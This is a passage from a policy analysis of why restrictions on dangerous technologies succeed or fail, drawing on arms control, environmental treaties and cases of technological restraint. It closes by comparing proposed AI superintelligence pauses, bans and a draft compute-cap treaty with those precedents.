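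All four sets of cases share a bias because they consist almost entirely of agreements that governments reached. The arms-control table includes a proposed ban on submarines that was never ratified, but most proposals that fail at that stage or earlier leave no treaty to code.

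## Restrictions that were never agreed, and restraint without agreements

A count of treaties leaves out both failed proposals and the technologies that people held back from without one. Even the treaties it includes aren't a fair sample, because governments chose which ones to sign.

| Selection effect | Error in a count of treaties |
|---|---|
| Failed proposals leave no treaty behind | Overstates the chance that a new proposal will succeed |
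| Rivals agree mostly where cheating is easy to see | Overstates the prospects for technologies that are hard to monitor |
| Governments sign what they already meant to do | Overstates how much treaties change behavior |
| People also hold back without a treaty | Understates how often restraint occurs |

These errors do not cancel out, because they distort the answers to different questions.

### The Baruch Plan

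In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed to put atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the proposal came about and why it failed.

Some scientists wanted international control before the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about it. Churchill responded that Bohr was close to committing "mortal crimes." After Hiroshima the idea won wide support, and in December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

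The first detailed American plan for international control of atomic energy, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, came largely from consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They assumed that inspections alone would not work, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out all the dangerous work. Countries could still run power plants, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. The authority would spread its facilities among countries so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that denaturing was impractical.

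President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and changed the plan. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no country able to veto the punishment in the Security Council. The Soviet Union would have to submit to a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The Americans could therefore learn what the Soviets had and then walk away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that under the plan, the Soviet Union would have to show its only two cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

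The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days with a proposal that reversed the sequence. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. This would have disarmed the United States first, and historians doubt that Moscow expected anyone to accept it.

In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. By then both superpowers had spent months negotiating mainly for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the two countries' combined arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

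Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe, and they expected their country to be the only one with it for many years. Any sequence of steps would also have favored one side.

American policymaking was also confused. A military plan of January 1946 assumed that the United States had 196 bombs when it had about seven. Baruch insisted on abolishing the veto, although critics pointed out that this would make little difference, since other countries could go to war with a violator whatever the Security Council did. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the Baruch Plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military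 power or a more accommodating Soviet leader.

The evidence that Stalin would have refused is strong. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. But such judgments are easier to make in hindsight, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

The plan became official American policy and reached a vote at the UN. A count that starts with signed treaties leaves out both the plan and the arms race that followed.

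### Why rivals seldom agree

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the openness needed to verify a deal can also expose a country to attack. The 1946 dispute over inspections is an example of this problem.

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals would both gain by agreeing to the outcome that a race would produce and saving the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would secretly cheat. A country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but inspectors who can find hidden weapons can also learn where to strike and how weak the defenses are. Sometimes no level of openness is both high enough to expose cheating and low enough to be safe.

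In their model, one country might arm in secret and the other watches for it. If the first country admits no inspectors, a deal is possible only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total the two countries save by having a deal, and also the most the rival can offer for compliance. G is how much better off the cheat would be once armed than if caught and punished, k is the cost of arming for one period, and δ is a discount on payoffs that come one period later. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

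With invented numbers, suppose that S is 20, G is 50, k is 1 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. If secret arming has a 20 percent chance of success per period, the rival must have at least a 31 percent chance of detecting it. If arming is faster and has a 30 percent chance, the required chance of detection rises to 57 percent. Now suppose that spying alone detects 10 percent of attempts, and that any inspections good enough to detect more than 40 percent would reveal enough to make an attack tempting. The two countries could then make a deal about the slower weapon but not about the faster one. (This simplifies the model a little, because inspections can also change the payoffs.)

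Arms control between the world wars fits this account. The great powers limited battleships without inspectors, since a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. They never agreed to limit aircraft or armies. Civilian factories could quickly switch to making warplanes, so a deal would have required inspections, and British officials feared that inspections would show how low Britain's military stocks had fallen.

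Better technology and cleverer inspections later made some deals possible. Talks on freezing American and Soviet missile forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later, once satellites could count missiles. In the early 1980s, while negotiating what became the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized it could not accept them itself. The two governments eventually settled for narrower inspections, which included using a sensor at a missile factory to identify banned missiles without revealing the technical details of the others.

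Iraq had reason to obstruct inspectors in the 1990s even after suspending its weapons programs. The agency that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

Other analysts put more weight on politics. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that arms control fails because America's rivals want to overturn the international order that it wants to preserve. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) treats why adversaries negotiate at all as a question to settle before enforcement. Coe and Vaynman respond to the political explanation by arguing that hostile aims wouldn't matter if monitoring were perfect and harmless, because cheating would gain nothing. That is true in their model, where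 both countries know what each outcome is worth. Real governments often disagree about who is stronger, which could prevent a deal even if inspections were safe.

The Biological Weapons Convention does not fit the theory well, because governments agreed to it without being able to monitor compliance. Western governments did think, however, that cheaters would gain little.

Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races in their examples account for almost 40 percent of world military spending over two centuries. This shows that the examples matter, but not what share of failed deals the problem explains. Their evidence is still enough to show that treaties are more common for weapons that outsiders can count from a distance. Because of this selection effect, the success rate of treaties is probably too optimistic for a technology that only intrusive inspectors could monitor.

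### Signing what they would have done anyway

Governments also choose how much a treaty will require of them. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that this undermines most attempts to judge treaties by compliance. They were replying to the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had observed that states obey most treaties although they rarely punish one another for violations. The Chayeses blamed most violations on vague wording, states' lack of capacity to comply or the time they need to change their behavior, so they favored helping violators over punishing them.

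Downs and his colleagues replied that compliance is high because most treaties are shallow. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting, so they need stronger enforcement.

Suppose a country would gain 1 point by breaking a shallow treaty and 10 by breaking a deep one, and other countries would impose a penalty of 5 in either case. The country would keep the shallow treaty and break the deep one. If governments foresee this and sign only shallow treaties, they will all comply and none will be punished. Their perfect compliance would not show that they would also keep a deep treaty with the same weak penalty.

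The Montreal Protocol partly supports this argument, because it became a deep treaty backed by trade measures. But its weak first version also supports the Chayeses' reply that negotiation can change what governments want. A shallow treaty can be a first step toward a deep one, although many treaties stay shallow.

Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) tested for selection statistically. It studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, which commits countries not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that countries that accepted this obligation were less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein objected that the countries most willing and able to do without restrictions were also the most likely to sign, partly for reasons missing from the data, such as political will. She modeled the decision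 to sign together with later behavior, so that unobserved factors could affect both. Once she allowed for these factors, the commitment itself did little to constrain countries and mostly screened for those already willing to comply.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 90 percent of treaty members and 60 percent of non-members avoid restrictions. If 85 percent of the members would have avoided them without signing, screening accounts for 25 of the 30 percentage points between the groups, and the treaty for the other 5.

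Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same journal that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. They also questioned the statistical assumptions von Stein needed to account for factors she could not observe. When they compared members with similar non-members, they still found that the commitment constrained behavior, but their method cannot account for unmeasured differences between the two groups.

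Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren ran a better test in 2009 by studying countries where political power shifted after they had accepted Article VIII. The new governments had not chosen the commitment, so their behavior was better evidence of whether it constrained them, and the researchers found that it did. This is decent evidence that treaties can outlast the preferences behind them, but it concerns payments for imports, and rivals may give much less weight to a promise about weapons.

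### Restraint without a treaty

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has compiled a list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, avoided or abandoned a technology. He cautions that many need much more analysis. His examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) include radiological "death dust," nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

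Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is. They remember the weapons that countries built and the arms-control treaties that collapsed, but a canceled project may leave few public records. When people hear of one, they tend to assume it would never have worked.

Nuclear weapons programs are unusual because there is at least a rough total. Maas estimates that countries undertook or considered about 31 to 38 of them, and says that most ended without a bomb. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons (the nine that have them today and South Africa), which implies that 68 to 74 percent of the programs did not produce one. This figure counts ideas that governments barely explored alongside serious projects. It also isn't a rate of voluntary restraint, because treaties, alliances and military attacks stopped some of the programs.

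The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The group has investigated three such cases.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition to research |
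| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Bans and costly regulation |
| Vaccine challenge trials for COVID-19 | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Caution by ethics boards |

Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the direct cost at only $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Scientists treated the subject as taboo until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an article about it. The number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009. Researchers attempted two outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, and opposition helped stop both. The restraint may not last, because in 2025 a British government agency,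 ARIA, announced funding for small outdoor experiments.

Nuclear power shows how restraint can slow a technology's development. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that reactors at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition raised costs directly and reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

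In a vaccine challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, which can show whether a vaccine works much sooner than waiting for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts thinks such trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. It attributes the delay partly to the incentives of ethics boards, whose members are blamed if a volunteer dies but get little credit if a trial saves lives. The first COVID-19 challenge study began in Britain in March 2021, after regulators had already authorized several vaccines. Rosenheck (2022) argues in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* that judgments about these studies' risks and benefits depended on their social and historical setting, so the estimate of lives lost is far from settled.

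### Were these technologies worth having?

An obvious objection is that many of the abandoned technologies didn't work, cost too much or had better alternatives. This applies to several of Maas's examples. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that gasoline cars were more masculine, but the electric cars' limited range explains it at least as well. He also includes Project West Ford, an American scheme to put millions of copper needles into orbit for radio communication. The needles did go into orbit in 1963, and ordinary satellites soon did the job better. The flying shuttle, another of his examples, came thousands of years after weaving, but apparently because nobody had thought of it sooner rather than because of restraint.

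Maas concedes that cost and doubts about feasibility explain some of the cases, and that motives are hard to separate, but he maintains that a few show real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion.

The objection applies to the AI Impacts cases in a subtler form, because the technologies would benefit society but perhaps not the people who would have to pay for them. The group estimates that geoengineering would bring a large country a net gain of about $10 billion a year, which is between a hundredth and a thousandth of the estimated global benefit. A vaccine company would not have captured most of the value of ending the pandemic sooner. AI Impacts says this uncertainty about who would gain is the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

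The objection applies least to nuclear power. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 even though they worked and the country would have received much of the benefit of keeping them. But Germany did this by law, so the case is evidence that national restrictions can work without a treaty, not that people restrain themselves.

When countries hold back without any restriction, the case is evidence of what would have happened anyway and should not count toward the success rate for restrictions. If countries often choose not to build dangerous weapons even without a treaty, treaties deserve less credit for the weapons that nobody built. A long list of such cases is therefore encouraging about technology in general, but it slightly weakens the case that treaties add much.

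### Can anyone estimate an adoption rate?

This evidence is not enough to estimate how often proposed restrictions are adopted. Coe and Vaynman say that arms control is rare, but they do not count proposals. Maas and AI Impacts looked for examples of restraint, so their collections cannot show how often restraint fails. The Baruch Plan and the unfinished UN treaty on cloning show only that some serious proposals fail.

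A campaigner's odds depend heavily on the missing number, which is the share of serious proposals that governments go on to agree or observe. Scharre and Lamberth's 71 percent success rate applies almost entirely to restrictions that got that far. If half of serious proposals do, about 36 percent of all serious proposals succeed, and if a tenth do, 7 percent succeed. These studies don't rule out either share.

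A fair sample would have to be drawn from records made before anyone knew the outcome, such as the agendas of disarmament conferences and the texts that governments submitted to the UN. Researchers would also need a fixed rule for what counts as a separate proposal, because the seven plans for controlling atomic energy from 1944 to 1946 that Zaidi and Dafoe summarize could count as seven failures or as one.

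Researchers would also need a rule for whether to count insincere proposals. Both superpowers used the 1946 talks for propaganda, which is a reason to exclude their plans. But historians look hardest for cynical motives when a negotiation has failed, so excluding proposals judged insincere in hindsight would remove mostly failures. Researchers could avoid this with a test that doesn't depend on motives, such as whether a government submitted a full text to a body with authority to negotiate.

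The result would also depend on how long each proposal was followed. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954. Five years later an informal moratorium was in place, and after ten years there was a partial treaty, but more than seventy years later the complete ban is still not in force. Researchers would have to follow every proposal for the same length of time and record partial adoption separately.

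To measure restraint without agreements, researchers would need a second sample that starts with technologies. They could use old research budgets and expert forecasts to list the technologies that people at the time thought feasible and valuable. They could then check which were built, which failed for technical or commercial reasons, and which people gave up although they still expected them to be valuable.

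## What separates the restrictions that worked from those that failed

Even without a reliable adoption rate, a forecaster can check whether a new restriction has the features that past successes had in common. Researchers have proposed many such predictors, but most rest on a few dozen cases and all have exceptions.

### Desirability and feasibility

Two legal scholars have listed predictors of whether restrictions on a weapon will succeed. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, drew six criteria from the historical record, hoping to improve predictions. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, drew eight traits from attempted outright bans. She counts a ban as successful only if governments enact it and it limits use of the weapon, and she concedes that each ban may be a unique case, the product of "hard work and happy coincidence."

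Scharre and Lamberth built on both lists and grouped the factors into desirability and feasibility. The desirability of arms control depends on a weapon's military value compared with its perceived horribleness, which covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate harm and threats to the political order. Each government in effect weighs its wish to keep the weapon against its wish that its enemies not have it. Feasibility depends on whether the line between what is allowed and what is banned is clear, whether armed forces can keep to it, whether governments can check on one another, and how many of them must cooperate. The table shows how the three sets of factors correspond.

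| Scharre and Lamberth | Watts | Crootof |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effectiveness | Demonstrated usefulness; uniqueness |
| Perceived horribleness | Wounds that medics can't readily treat; disruptiveness | Unnecessary suffering; indiscriminate harm |
| Clarity | – | Narrow, clear terms |
| Ability to comply | – | – |
| Ability to verify | – | – |
| Number of countries needed | – | How many countries support the ban, and which |
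| No separate place | Novelty; wide deployment; notoriety | Existing rules; public campaigns |

All three works treat a weapon's usefulness as the most important obstacle to restricting it. For chemicals and lines of research, the equivalent obstacle is what companies or scientists would have to give up. The main additional factors are verification and the ability to comply.

### The value of what is given up, and the substitutes for it

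Governments put their own security first, so they resist giving up a weapon that could decide a war. Lamberth and Scharre illustrate this in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* by comparing nuclear with chemical weapons. Most of the world has renounced chemical weapons, which are less useful, but the governments that have nuclear weapons have kept them, even though they are far more horrible. The recent departures from the landmine treaty also fit this pattern, since the countries that left had the most reason to fear a Russian invasion.

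Herzog (2025) points out in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* that legally giving up nuclear weapons is risky for every state, because none can foresee its security needs decades ahead. Most states have done it anyway, but many of them either couldn't have afforded one or were protected by an ally, so the value of having a bomb has to be judged country by country.

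A weapon's military usefulness has to be judged on evidence from before the restriction, such as war plans and budgets. If analysts call a weapon useless because armies gave it up, uselessness will seem to predict every successful restriction. By that standard, biological weapons had some value before they were banned, at least to the Soviet Union.

A technology is easier to give up when there is a substitute. Governments could easily ban bullets that leave glass shards in the body, because ordinary bullets disable soldiers just as well. The superpowers could stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963 because they could test them underground. But substitutes don't guarantee compliance, as the CFC-11 breach in China showed.

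A restriction does not always need a substitute at the start. The prospect of regulation helped bring about the substitutes for CFCs, and a forecaster who lowered the Montreal Protocol's odds of success because it lacked substitutes would have missed that effect.

### How many must agree

Each additional government has its own interests and might refuse to agree. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Scott Barrett adds that threats to punish cheats become less credible as more governments take part.

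Countries can enforce a pollution agreement by threatening to stop cutting pollution if one of them cheats, but this threat can be less believable when the agreement has many members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country loses 3 points by cutting pollution, and that its cut gives every country, itself included, 2 points. If two countries have a deal and one breaks it, the other loses a point by carrying on alone (2 − 3 = −1), so its threat to stop is believable. If ten have a deal and one breaks it, the remaining nine each get 15 points by carrying on (9 × 2 − 3) and nothing if they all stop, so the cheat can expect them to carry on. Something like this happened when the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and other countries implemented it anyway. The Montreal Protocol avoided the problem by restricting trade, a penalty that didn't require its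 members to start polluting again.

Lamberth and Scharre think arms control was easier during the Cold War because it often required the consent of only two governments. Poirier and Hoffman report suggestive evidence that treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators weaken the terms until everyone can accept them.

The number of parties does not always decide the outcome. The Baruch Plan needed agreement mainly between Washington and Moscow, and it failed, while the Montreal Protocol includes every UN member and largely succeeded. Young argues that environmental agreements need the largest possible coalition because outsiders are tempted to let others do the work. This is compatible with the view that fewer parties make agreement easier if a treaty can start with a few essential members and attract the rest later.

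Which countries agree can matter as much as how many. Breitmeier and colleagues examined whether power favored the "pushers," the countries pressing for action, and how this correlated with an agreement's contribution to compliance. The correlation was 0.53 (on a scale from −1 to 1) where the parties' interests clashed most and −0.14 where they largely converged. Powerful supporters therefore seem to help most when other countries are reluctant.

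### A clear line

Simple rules are easier for rivals to coordinate on, and violations of them are easier to recognize. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before the First World War, for example, governments outlawed poison gas only when it was released by projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres was technically legal.

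Some rules are clear but hard to keep. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew on board before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships. In 1940 Britain and Germany both avoided bombing cities until German aircraft flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler launched the Blitz.

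The American and Soviet missile treaties are the main counterexample, because their rules were complicated and both countries mostly kept them for years. But the treaties had only two parties, and they limited what each could build in peacetime rather than how it could fight. Detail by itself doesn't seem to hurt. Breitmeier and colleagues found in the International Regimes Database that agreements with deep or dense rules had better compliance and did more to alleviate the problems they addressed.

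A clear limit can also become outdated. The ban on blinding lasers avoids this by prohibiting weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, whatever the laser's power. So far it has held. The Biological Weapons Convention also defines violations by purpose, which has kept it current but made violations hard to prove.

### Verification

Agreeing to a restriction is less risky for a government that can detect cheating early, because it can respond before it loses much. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts disarmament with trade, where partners exchange concessions and a country that loses market access can bring a claim against the one responsible. In disarmament, every country has an interest in whether each of the others complies, so independent inspection matters more.

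The discovery of the CFC-11 breach and the Soviet Union's long concealment of its germ weapons both support the idea that restrictions work better when compliance can be verified. But the landmine and cluster-munition treaties restrained their members for years without formal inspections, although members do have to be open about destroying their stockpiles. Good verification also failed to save the INF Treaty, because it exposes secret cheating but can't stop a government from leaving openly.

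Poirier and Hoffman found no association between oversight or transparency provisions and the effectiveness of treaties outside trade and finance. Like their other results, this is weak evidence about weapons, because requiring countries to report on human rights is very different from counting missiles by satellite.

### Enforcement and legal form

Hoffman and colleagues' statistical review compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, which includes financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, showed promise. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties without enforcement mechanisms are unlikely to be worth the effort.

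Young, by contrast, reports that making an agreement legally binding doesn't ensure higher compliance. Breitmeier and colleagues compared binding with nonbinding rules while holding other factors constant one at a time. Binding rules had an average correlation of 0.05 with compliance, which is close to zero. Their average correlation with improvement in the problem was −0.27, so binding rules were associated with less progress. This may be because governments become more reluctant to bind themselves as the rules become more demanding, though the data only weakly support this explanation.

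These results are consistent because a restriction's legal form is separate from its enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding but has no reliable penalty for violations. The NIH guidelines of 1976 were not a statute, but NIH could cut off funding to scientists who broke them.

Researchers disagree about how well enforcement works. Breitmeier and colleagues found that environmental agreements relying on enforcement did about as well as those that helped members comply, the approach Chayes and Chayes favored. In the data from Miles and colleagues, selective incentives (rewards or penalties that depend on what each party does) made little difference to problem-solving.

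The most plausible explanation for the conflicting findings on penalties is that penalties matter mainly when governments gain from cheating, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued. Young likewise thinks enforcement matters less when the parties have no incentive to cheat or when the agreement can succeed even if most of them don't comply. Penalties should then show a larger effect in reviews of treaties that governments are tempted to break than in reviews of treaties that are easier to keep. The effect may also be smaller than it looks, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

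Many penalties never appear in a treaty's text, so a researcher who looked only for penalty clauses would miss them. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led the other side to violate them too. They think fear of such retaliation restrains governments far more than a treaty's legal status does. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, had no formal agreement on neutron bombs, but both held back from deploying them.

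### Certainty about the harm

People accept a restriction more readily if they are confident that the harm is real, and they have less to argue about if they agree on its cause. Breitmeier and colleagues searched both environmental collections for combinations of conditions that went with success or failure. A good understanding of the problem appeared in every combination that went with high effectiveness in the larger collection, and in all but one in the smaller collection, which came from Miles and colleagues. Poor understanding appeared in six of the nine combinations that went with low effectiveness in the smaller collection, so agreements also failed for other reasons.

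Understanding a technology's harm is not enough to make a restriction work, since everyone knows what nuclear weapons do. It isn't always necessary either. Scientists paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 because of a risk nobody had demonstrated, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had established the cause of the ozone hole. Governments also banned blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed before anyone had used them. Most of these commitments required little sacrifice at the time, which may be why weak evidence was enough.

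An agreement can also produce the knowledge it needs, as the Montreal Protocol's expert panels did. In the data from Miles and colleagues, agreements that improved knowledge were much more likely to change behavior, with an average correlation of 0.59.

### Nineteen to one and one to eight

Miles and colleagues' most striking result combines three conditions: whether the problem is benign or malign, how well people understand it, and how capable the regime is. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* explains that a problem is benign when the parties want the same thing and becomes more malign as their preferences diverge. A regime's capability depends on its institutions, the distribution of power and the skill of its leaders.

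Success here means a significant or major improvement in behavior. When a capable regime dealt with a fairly well-understood problem that wasn't malign, the odds of success were 19 to 1. When a weak regime faced a malign and highly uncertain problem, they were 1 to 8. Odds convert to probabilities as follows:

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

The favorable odds give 19/20, or 95 percent. The unfavorable odds give (1/8) / (9/8) = 1/9, or 11 percent.

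Both figures come from a data set with only 37 usable cases. If they were simple counts, 19 successes in 20 cases and 1 in 9, the 95 percent intervals would run from about 76 to 99 percent and from about 2 to 44 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because the cases overlap. The contrast between easy and hard problems is probably real, but neither figure is precise enough to apply to a new restriction.

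Because all three conditions change at once, the comparison can't show which matters most. When Breitmeier and colleagues separated them, conflict between the parties' interests was only weakly associated with changed behavior in this data set, while uncertainty was more strongly associated with it. Conflict and uncertainty together were especially harmful. Young thinks design often matters more than how hard the problem is. Generally friendly countries have done badly at conserving Atlantic tuna, while Cold War rivals created a successful regime for Antarctica.

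### How much cheating the aim can survive

The same level of compliance can be enough for one restriction and useless for another. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett distinguishes between public goods, which benefit even those who don't contribute to them, according to whether they depend on everyone's combined effort or on the weakest effort. Protecting the ozone layer is an aggregate aim because it depends on total emissions. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link aim, since one country that fails to eliminate it can undo the work of all the others.

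As an illustration, suppose that each country has a 95 percent chance of complying, independently of the rest, and that all contribute equally.

| Countries | Expected share of an aggregate aim achieved | Chance of achieving a weakest-link aim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% |
| 50 | 95% | 8% |

For a 90 percent chance of achieving the weakest-link aim with 20 countries, each would need a 99.5 percent chance of complying.

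The earlier cases also differ in how much noncompliance they could tolerate. The ozone layer's recovery continued despite the CFC-11 breach, and the 1963 test ban could reduce fallout even though France and China did not join. But a single secret program could defeat the stated aim of the Biological Weapons Convention, and one scientist was enough to break the restrictions on heritable editing.

Barrett later expanded the classification in *Why Cooperate?*, which AI Impacts (2016) summarizes. The expanded version has a "mutual restraint" category for goods that depend on countries not doing something, such as bans on nuclear testing and biotechnology research. Barrett rates enforcement as challenging for this category, as he does for aggregate aims and most weakest-link ones. However, aims within the category differ in how much cheating they can tolerate. A test ban meant to reduce fallout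 can still work if countries conduct a few tests, but a research ban meant to keep anyone from creating a dangerous organism may fail if a single laboratory violates it.

Weakest-link aims also reduce the incentive to contribute. An engineered germ released anywhere could threaten every country, but a country that prevents a release gets only a fraction of the benefit. Barrett therefore expects governments to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes a current version of the problem. Companies sell made-to-order genetic material, and people seeking dangerous material could turn to a provider that no government regulates.

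Smallpox eradication shows that an aim can succeed even when one country's failure would defeat it. Eradicating the disease cost about $100 million more than controlling it would have, and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The incentives were unusually good, because even the last country to eliminate smallpox would then be able to stop vaccinating. Weapons often create the opposite incentive, because the last country to keep one would be the only country that has it.

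### Explaining the past and predicting the future

Researchers identified all of these predictors from cases whose outcomes they already knew. Seven yes-or-no predictors can combine in 128 ways, while Scharre and Lamberth's table has only 41 attempts with known outcomes. With so few cases, an analyst can nearly always find a combination that separates the successes from the failures, and can explain each exception by adding another factor. Several predictors, such as the clarity of a rule or the capability of a regime, also require judgment, and someone who knows that a treaty collapsed may find its wording vaguer than its negotiators did.

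The statistical models often misclassify even the cases they were built on. Breitmeier and colleagues applied the main factors from the earlier project to the larger database to identify which agreements had contributed most to improving the problem. The model was right 63 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for a coin toss. Adding other features of the agreements raised this to as much as 81 percent, but nobody tested the expanded models on new cases, so some of that gain may disappear outside the original data.

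Governments have often misjudged how a new technology would develop, and a forecaster scoring the same predictors in advance would probably have made similar mistakes. In 1907 they prohibited the bombing of "undefended" cities, without foreseeing how poorly air defenses would protect defended ones. In 1899 they banned expanding bullets in war as especially cruel. Police forces now use them widely, partly because they are less likely to pass through the target and hit a bystander.

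## How an AI restriction compares with the historical cases

How well the historical record fits AI depends on the proposed restriction. A voluntary pause, a national ban and an international treaty need different people to agree, and they resemble different historical cases. Most of the proposals below aim to keep anyone from building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) until somebody knows how to control it.

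### Three kinds of restriction

In a voluntary pause, the companies that train the most advanced models stop for a while. This needs no law, but any company can resume when it likes, and a company that never joined can use the time to catch up.

A national ban has legal force, but only inside one country. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. To reach developers in other countries, the bill would also commit the government to seeking international agreements.

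A treaty could cover every country with a serious developer. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published a full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would limit compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Its main provisions are:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
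- Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility open to inspection.
- Governments would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.
- Members would not sell AI chips to outsiders. As a last resort, they could sabotage or attack the data centers of a country that was trying to build superintelligence.

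The United States and China would run the system, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between only the two countries might gain a couple of years.

The cap is strict enough that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that exceed it. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found that other treaty proposals set their main threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a 10,000-fold range, so advocates of a treaty haven't agreed on where to set the limit. Above some of these thresholds, developers would face tests and oversight rather than a ban. The European Union's AI Act likewise imposes extra duties on models above 10²⁵ FLOP without prohibiting them.

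### The draft treaty's precedents

Scher and colleagues name a precedent for nearly every article of their draft. The table adds how some of those precedents turned out.

| Provision | Precedent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical cap | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Weapons designers did most of their work below the limit |
| A cap below current levels | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Navies scrapped dozens of ships, but Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty lapsed two years later |
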